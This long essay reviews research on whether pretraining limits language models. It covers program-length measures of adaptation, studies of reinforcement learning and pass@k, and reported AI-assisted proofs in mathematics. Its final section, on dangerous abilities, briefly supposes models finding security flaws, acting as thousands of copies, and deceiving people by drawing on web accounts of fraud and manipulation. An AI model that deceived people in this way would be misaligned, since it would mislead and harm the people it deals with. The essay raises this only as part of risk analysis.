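They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ:

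C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This program has no language model to call on, so it must contain everything it needs, including enough English to read the problems. The second quantity, C(T_δ | θ), is the one introduced at the start, in which the program can also use a model with weights θ. The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

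Suppose the shortest stand-alone program for school mathematics took 10 gigabytes, and access to a model cut this to one megabyte. The model would then be supplying nearly all the information needed. But addition in base 9 takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so access to a model shortens the program by almost nothing, however well the model can add.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. This is much weaker than Yang's version because "many" allows exceptions.

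Working programs give only upper bounds on these lengths. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, including programs that seem to run forever, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference, because the result could be too high or too low. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore report only the second quantity.

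They looked for short programs containing either a prompt, a set of examples to train on, or a LoRA patch. They used the model to compress any text in the program. If the model gives a token probability p, the token takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Examples that resemble the pretraining text therefore take fewer bits to include.

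### What adaptation cost

The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The other tasks were translating English to French, scored by overlap with human translations (BLEU), and following instructions that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase".

| Pretrained model | Task | Score reached | Program length |
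|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| Olmo 3 32B | Mathematics | 78.4% | 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 34.4 BLEU | 499 bytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 67.6% (its best) | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instructions | 68.5% (its best) | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 58.4% (its best) | 6.2 gigabytes |

Among the shortest programs, those built around a prompt generally did best. Their Python code alone takes 463 bytes, so if the 545-byte program was one of these, its compressed prompt took up only about 80 bytes. Before adaptation, Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 in translation, so 499 bytes added nearly 12 points.

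Pretraining was essential to these results. When the researchers tried the same methods on a copy of Olmo 3 7B with random weights, its best score in mathematics was 1.1%.

The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 is probably a large overestimate. It is about the size of all the model's weights, which suggests that the best program contained a complete fine-tuned copy. The mathematics examples compress to about 4 megabytes, so a program could in principle include them and repeat the training, which would make it more than a thousand times shorter.

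The table is also a partial answer to the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues. If higher scores require more bits, one would expect the curve to keep rising with more data, and the definition allows for this by fixing the score first. For Olmo 3 32B, programs much longer than 151 kilobytes brought little further improvement in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the highest scores may take considerably more information than any of their programs contained.

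After post-training, the models needed much shorter programs. Extending a program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, and SmolLM3's best score in mathematics rose to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model had learned in pretraining easier to access.

The fall has two other possible causes. The post-training data for both models included training material for the mathematics and instruction tests, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. Their "pretrained" models were also snapshots from before midtraining, a stage that used another 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo 3 7B. Midtraining may therefore explain part of the effect too.

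SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion distinct tokens in post-training to obtain this information, and the final short program doesn't include any of those tokens.

### From a limit to a price

On this measure, pretraining sets no absolute limit. A program with access to a model can always ignore it, so C(T_δ | θ) is never greater than C(T_δ), and it is finite for any task that some program can do. This follows from the definitions, not from evidence about language models. But the measure makes precise the claim that pretraining affects how much must be added to solve a task. If pretraining contributed nothing to a task, access to the model would not shorten the program, and the more it contributed, the shorter the program could be.

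So far, researchers have measured only familiar tasks. To estimate how many bits an unfamiliar task requires, they could take pairs of models whose pretraining differed in one subject, such as the 1930 model and its web twin, and compare how many bits each needs to reach the same score in software repair. A large, consistent gap would be a useful estimate of how many bits the missing text would have saved, even if the true minimum for each model remained unknown.

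Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. A ten-digit combination contains only about 33 bits, but someone without it may need billions of attempts to open the lock. Training for some of the patches used up to 395,000 mathematics examples, but the program length includes only the finished patch.

The measure also excludes the computation that a program uses when it runs. A few lines of code could make a model generate millions of sums, check its own answers and train on the correct ones. Because the program is so short, the adaptation would count as superficial, even if the model had learned to add only after pretraining.

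## Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

A model that generates sums, checks its own answers and trains on the correct ones is doing a simple form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training needs no worked solutions from people or other models, only a way to check the final answer. But the model learns only from solutions it wrote itself. If training can only reinforce what the model already produces, a limit set by pretraining might remain even after very long training.

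### How the training works

The most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights to make better-than-average answers more probable and worse-than-average answers less probable.

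The comparison in the third step is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The same value applies to every token of an answer, so a bad step in a solution that happens to end correctly becomes more probable too.

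If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every value is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. Such groups are common on hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that if a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92.3% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists zero-advantage groups among the method's fundamental limitations.

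Training on easier problems may still help the model with such a problem, because it uses the same weights for all of them. But that training can also make a correct answer to the hard problem less likely.

An idealised version of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 100, a success rate of 1% becomes about 50%, and a rate of one in a million becomes about one in ten thousand. A rate of zero stays at zero, as a prior of zero does under Bayes's rule. But *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every token some probability, so no finite answer has a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the result depends on whether correct answers are common enough for training to find them.

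### Measuring success over many attempts

The Python tests of the 1930 model used pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. Pass@k is the same measure for k attempts, and a model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers usually collect n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

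where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%. But with 18 attempts per problem the base model is slightly ahead, and with 100 its pass rate is 99%, compared with 60% for the trained model.

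### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on all six mathematics benchmarks when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming and problems with images gave similar results, though those experiments started from instruction-tuned models.

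They also followed a 7-billion-weight model during training. The table shows its scores on competition problems that it had not practised.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline does not always occur. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three algorithms beat the base model by a fraction of a point. All six beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. These runs made correct answers far more frequent but barely changed which problems the model could solve.

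The starting models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed, but it missed four that the starting model had solved.

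Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what reinforcement learning can achieve. They contrast this with distillation, fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. The stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would almost never have written. So the limit they found applies to a model learning from its own attempts, and later training on other data can raise that limit.

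### Solutions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem, because an average can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the test, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The table compares five trained models with the models they were trained from.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
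|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion weights | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL's gains were mostly outside mathematics, in areas such as logic puzzles, code and factual questions. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL version got 96% right in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised the one-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts.

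Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in every n attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in n attempts. Two runs of the same unchanged model would then have different outcomes on that problem nearly half the time. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so having more losses than gains is good evidence of a real decline. The 48 gains are weaker evidence that the model became able to solve 48 new problems.

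ProRL's starting model had also been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Some of the lost solutions may have come from that fine-tuning, so the table is better evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning than about the limits of pretraining data.

Zhou explains the losses as a side effect of small groups. A rare correct solution seldom appears in a group of eight answers, so training seldom reinforces it. Practice on other problems also makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution may disappear before the model has sampled it often enough. To test this, Zhou ignored the rewards on problems that the base model failed eight times out of eight, and used a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on them. Across three training runs of a 7-billion-weight model, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. Some of the loss is therefore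 avoidable, though Zhou does not claim that the method finds solutions the base model lacked.

### Ability or lucky guessing?

With thousands of attempts, a model can get many answers right by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers between them. An instruction-tuned Qwen model solved every question when given 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve 97% of the questions within 100 attempts.

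AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and 8,192 would include it more than 99.9% of the time. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for ProRL's starting model and 83.3% for the trained model, both below what random guessing would score. Models do not guess evenly, and many of these answers probably came from sound reasoning, but the starting model's lead of three problems out of 30 is weak evidence that it can solve more.

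Luck does not explain all the results, however. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also caught up in programming, where a set of software tests is very hard to pass by guessing.

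Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On unfamiliar variants of five kinds of mathematics problem, their starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

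pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

For large k, nearly all the weight falls on values of τ close to zero, where rare successes and lucky guesses count most.

Cover@τ is a better guide to how useful a model is, but it doesn't show whether training made new problems solvable. At a high threshold it measures reliability, and everyone agrees that reinforcement learning improves that. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32. This reduces the role of luck, but it would also miss real solutions that a base model finds once in 200 attempts. The best evidence on whether pretraining limits what a model can solve comes from sampling many attempts and checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

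### Longer training and help from a teacher

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that training first narrows what a model can solve and may later widen it. Their simplest example has three possible answers: a common good one, a rare better one and a common wrong one. At first the model mostly samples the two common answers, so training makes the good one more probable and the wrong one less probable. Once the wrong answer has nearly disappeared, the rare answer earns more than the group's average reward whenever it is sampled, so training starts to make it more probable.

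The expected change in the model's internal score for answer v is

E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where π(v) is the current probability of the answer, A(v) is its value compared with the group, η is the size of the training step, and the sum runs over all other answers u. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, an answer that the model almost never gives hardly changes, however good it is.

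To shift a model from a common good answer to a rare one, reinforcement learning needs to give the rare answer a higher reward. A simple checker gives both a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor the rare one. Yao and colleagues reply that other terms in the training formula can favor some correct answers over others, but these are less dependable than a higher reward.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO left its pass@256 on AIME 2025 unchanged at 46.7%. A variant that learned only from below-average answers, by making them less probable, raised it to 66.7%, a gain of six problems out of 30. This is promising evidence that the choice of method matters. But the scores are for finished models, so they do not show whether the range of problems one model can solve narrows and then widens during training.

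The training records in *The Invisible Leash?* are evidence against the two-stage account. A 1.5-billion-weight model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through training, then ended at 66.7% after 300 steps. That may be too few steps to test the account, but ProRL's developers built it for unusually long training, and it still lost more solvable problems than it gained.

Cai and colleagues instead gave models help with the problems that ordinary training cannot use. In each of three rounds, they made 256 attempts at every training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning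 lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

The method combined reinforcement learning with the teacher's solutions, and without a comparison that used the teacher alone, we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. A DeepSeek reasoning model got 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, whereas the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49.8%. If limits on length or format lowered some models' scores, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer within those limits.

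Results from training without a teacher are mixed. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a self-training method that kept an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model ahead of its base version on four mathematics benchmarks, at every number of attempts per problem up to 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the base version caught up at only four attempts.

### How much must pretraining supply?

To find out what reinforcement learning needs from earlier training, researchers have to know what that training contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models, with only 100 million weights, from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic operations told as a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A solution counted as correct only if every required step and the final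 answer were right, so lucky guesses had little effect on pass@128.

In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on about 200,000 problems, using a different difficulty range for each model. On problems in the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

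The result was different for longer problems. The pretrained model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Practising on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Practising on problems with 17 to 20 operations led to little progress, presumably because too few attempts succeeded.

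Reinforcement learning enabled the model that practised on 11 to 14 operations to solve longer problems than any it had trained on. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that such training only makes existing solutions more frequent. However, the operations were familiar, and the model learned to chain more of them together. This resembles building a new task from known subtasks in a prompt, except that no one gave the model a plan.

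Another experiment varied the share of school problems in the pretraining data. That data included zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but any school problems were the simplest kind, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. The model failed to transfer its skill to school problems when they made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but when they made up 1%, it could solve school problems with as many as 20 operations.

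The 1% figure depends on the setup. When the school problems in pretraining covered every length, 0.1% was enough, and the models improved at them even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When the simplest school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning also had to include enough of them. Including 1% helped little, while 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

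These percentages don't carry over to web text. One percent of ten trillion tokens is 100 billion, far more than a corpus could include on most subjects. The models with no school problems in pretraining may also have struggled even to understand the questions, since they had seen little or no text about schools. A model trained on the web has usually seen at least some text related to a problem.

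A model can also gain the missing knowledge after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared midtraining on worked solutions with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute. They estimated that reinforcement learning on 102,400 problems, with six attempts at each, takes as much compute as midtraining on about 2.1 billion tokens. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, using 80% of the compute for midtraining gave the best pass@1. For longer problems, using 80% for reinforcement learning worked better. With more total compute, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the longest problems.

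These results support a weaker limit than the one claimed. Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes to learn from. Pretraining can provide them, but so can midtraining and fine-tuning, as they did for the 1930 model that learned to repair software.

### From small open models to frontier training

None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The largest model had 32 billion weights, most had 14 billion or fewer, and the controlled study used far smaller ones. In the problem-by-problem comparison, the 14-billion-weight models had much smaller net losses than ProRL. This is weak evidence that the losses shrink with size, because those models were also trained differently and had fewer unsolved problems left to gain. The 9-point deficit on Minerva occurred in a larger model, with 32 billion weights.

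Frontier developers can also go beyond these experiments by training for longer, adding solutions from other models, and letting a model work through many steps with tools and feedback. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

All-wrong groups are a problem for models of any size, but the difficulty is mostly the amount of compute needed to find a correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. A developer could run more attempts, or first raise the success rate by training on easier problems, as in the controlled study. AI systems have now solved open problems in mathematics, but without access to their base models, outsiders cannot tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

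## Does the claim rule out new discoveries or dangerous abilities?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues draw two wider conclusions from their study of 90 models. The first is that language models are limited to "extending existing patterns rather than enabling truly novel inference steps", however powerful extrapolation from the whole web may be. The second is that some people overstated the danger when they argued that models pose an existential threat because they might solve tasks well beyond their training data.

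Both conclusions go well beyond the experiments. The models were small, and every test used questions with known answers, so the study could not directly show whether a model can discover anything. AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which is much better evidence on that question.

### Three results in mathematics

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, meaning more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

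The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn n complex numbers into n others using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains that, according to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial. This is true with one variable, because a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a map by calculating its determinant and finding two points that it sends to the same place. Tao notes that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map.

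The Riemann hypothesis is roughly that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it.

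The Riemann proof establishes a general statement, which is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at searching for odd cases. The other two results are counterexamples, and might suggest that idea if taken alone.

Some answers may also have been in the training data already. Lists of open problems can be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website of Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture may be another case where training data contributed. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a mathematician whose unfinished draft went online in January 2025, and who believes that AI models had absorbed it 18 months later. This doesn't establish that the counterexample came from the draft, but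 it is hard for outsiders to rule that out.

Unpublished problems avoid most of this difficulty. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju built with colleagues. Other physicists contributed small findings they had never published, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. It could not have memorised the answers, though it could have learned the methods from published physics.

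### Which ideas were new?

The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the Erdős result a real conceptual advance, according to a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's (Zhang, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). He thinks the model did not find the answer by simple brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. But it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

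The Riemann proof has a similar mixture. Alpöge (2026) calls it a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a parallel problem about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a function that vanishes at each of them several times over. If the function has degree D and vanishes m times at each of N points, then

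N × m ≤ D

so a high multiplicity m forces the count N to be small. Nothing so simple works for whole numbers, because multiplicity comes from differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge found a simpler setting that combined two different ideas, one of which was already new, and steered the work toward a similar situation for the primes. There, he and Claude looked at theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric kind of function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √X of them for a sum of length X, with each lift imitating one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge says that this one line would astonish fellow mathematicians, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

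The other main tools also have long histories. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory alongside the theta lifts. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a working guide with an inventory of the published results that the proof uses.

Whether the chain of √X lifts was a "truly novel inference step" depends on what counts as a step. Each step in a Lean proof follows fixed rules, and Rubinstein's check showed that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If a step is a single logical move, no proof written in Lean contains a novel one, including proofs by humans. If a step is a line of argument that nobody had taken before, the chain of lifts appears to qualify, which would make the first conclusion false for the AI systems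 of 2026. Defenders of the conclusion could still say that a novel step requires a new concept, and that this proof only combined existing concepts in a new way.

### Trained systems and their base models

These discoveries came from heavily post-trained systems, often using a lot of computation. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The successful group used roughly 10,000 agents at once and took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution. The agents worked on different versions of the problem, and an intermediate result about a related set of equations was fed back into the search.

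Discovery does not always require a lot of computation at the time of solving. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve all ten would cost roughly $2,000. But all of these systems had extensive training after pretraining, so none of the results shows what a base model could do with examples in its prompt.

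Bonial and colleagues could add that their version of the claim excludes agents and systems with tools. They could also point to Alpöge's role, since in their theory, a prompt directs a model to the relevant priors, and Alpöge chose the direction. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage is unsure how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computation, but guesses that it was some of both.

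Whatever post-training does, the limit set by pretraining does not rule out major discoveries. If post-training gave these systems abilities that their base models lacked, then pretraining did not limit what they could solve. If it only made existing abilities reliable, as some of the pass@k experiments suggest, then the limit still allows a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The sceptics' case from physics

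A famous conjecture in mathematics is already a precise statement to prove or disprove, but a discovery in physics may require someone to find the statement first. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot do this, using the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. If we know that rain makes streets wet and that it has rained, we can deduce that the street is wet. If we see wet streets after many rainy days, we can infer the rule by induction. If we know the rule and see a wet street, we can suppose by abduction that it has rained. Zahavy also uses "abduction" to mean inventing a new rule to explain a surprising observation.

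The test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory was so accurate that its only known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced the new theory from so little data, and that Einstein could not have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks that Einstein arrived at them by imagining physical situations, and that a model would need a consistent simulation of the physical world to do the same.

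The account of Einstein is more convincing than the claim about language models. When a model repairs software, it has to guess why a test failed, which is ordinary abduction. The missing ability would therefore have to be something narrower, such as inventing new rules, and the fact that no one has seen models do this so far doesn't show that they are "structurally incapable" of it.

The Riemann proof does not refute Zahavy, who accepts that a modern model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's assumptions, since any proof is formally a deduction from axioms. That already allows far more than the first conclusion of Bigoulaeva and colleagues seems to. Zahavy's proposed limit also has a different cause, the lack of a physical simulation, so more pretraining text would not remove it.

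Mullainathan and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model can predict well without finding the underlying law. As Zhang describes the study, they gave an AI model for orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. All of these systems follow the same rule for gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model learned something from the data, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

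The orbital model resembles GPT-4, which could decode a cipher with a shift of 3 but not one with a shift of 2. Training to predict gave both models rules that worked for particular cases, although a single simple rule would have covered them all. This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone leads a model to general laws. But the orbital model was a specialised predictor, so its results are weaker evidence about a reasoning model that can propose a formula, test it with a program and try again.

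A third kind of evidence comes from models trained only on old text. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. According to Zhang, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and it failed most of the time, mainly imitating the language of old physics books.

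These failures are weak evidence of what a frontier system could do with the same text. Even talkie, the 1930 model, is small by current standards, and no historical model has had post-training comparable to that behind the results in mathematics. The test is also so hard that nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A graded series of later discoveries, from small corrections to whole theories, would be a more informative test.

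### Could a test separate new concepts from recombination?

A new concept is hard to distinguish from a new combination of old ones. In a formal language such as Lean, one can repeatedly replace defined terms with their definitions until only basic terms remain. Every defined concept in Lean's library, including those that people regard as great inventions, is therefore a combination of earlier ones. So a new concept must differ from other combinations in what it is useful for.

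Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* measures the range of mathematics that a proof draws on. With Claude's help, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two by AI and three by people, into 35 fields and counted how often a step used a result from another field. The Riemann proof had the widest range, with an effective number of 12 fields, and the highest share of links between fields, at 29%. This fits the view that AI succeeds by combining distant areas, as does Zador's remark that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics.

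But the comparison is rough. Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned whole files to fields automatically, and for two of the proofs used only file names. The Riemann proof may also span a wider range of fields than it needs to. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long, and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it will turn out to be unnecessary.

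A more direct test would ask whether a definition from an AI proof makes other proofs shorter. The saving from a definition d could be

S(d) = Σ [ℓ(T) − ℓ(T | d)] − ℓ(d)

where ℓ(T) is the length of the shortest known proof of theorem T without d, ℓ(T | d) is the length with d available, ℓ(d) is the length of the definition, and the sum runs over theorems that d was not designed for. A positive total would mean that d captured something of general use. Mullainathan similarly proposes judging AI systems on how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as on how well they predict.

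The test would replace an argument about words with something people could measure, but it has limits. A shorter proof that nobody has found could change the total, and mathematicians may take years to discover what a concept is good for. The test also can't show whether the idea was already in the training text, which would require a model with a known cutoff. It is too early to try the test on the Riemann proof because mathematicians are still working out its main ideas. Until someone has such a result, the evidence supports saying that AI systems have made important discoveries largely by combining existing ideas, but it leaves open whether they can form concepts as fruitful as the best human ones.

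### From a limit to low risk

Whether the claim rules out dangerous abilities depends on the argument for danger. One argument is that larger models might suddenly gain abilities that nobody predicted, including dangerous ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues reply that larger models are better at using what is in their data. If they are right, that argument is weaker. But this doesn't show that other routes to danger are less likely, and several of them need only abilities already found on the web.

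A model can find new security flaws by extending an existing pattern, because many programs contain familiar kinds of mistake that it can recognise in new code. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that AI was credited in most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, but in only a small share of the extra flaws for Firefox and Microsoft products. So far, databases of flaws that attackers have actually exploited have grown much more slowly than databases of known flaws. Disclosure also helps people to fix the flaws.

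Ten thousand copies of a system using the same skill at once could do unusual damage, even if thousands of people already have that skill. The web also contains many accounts of fraud, manipulation and sabotage, so a model limited by web data could still deceive people. The limit would make a model safe only if the data lacked whatever a dangerous act requires. Developers can try to filter this information out, but a filtered model may still use the missing facts if someone puts them in its prompt.

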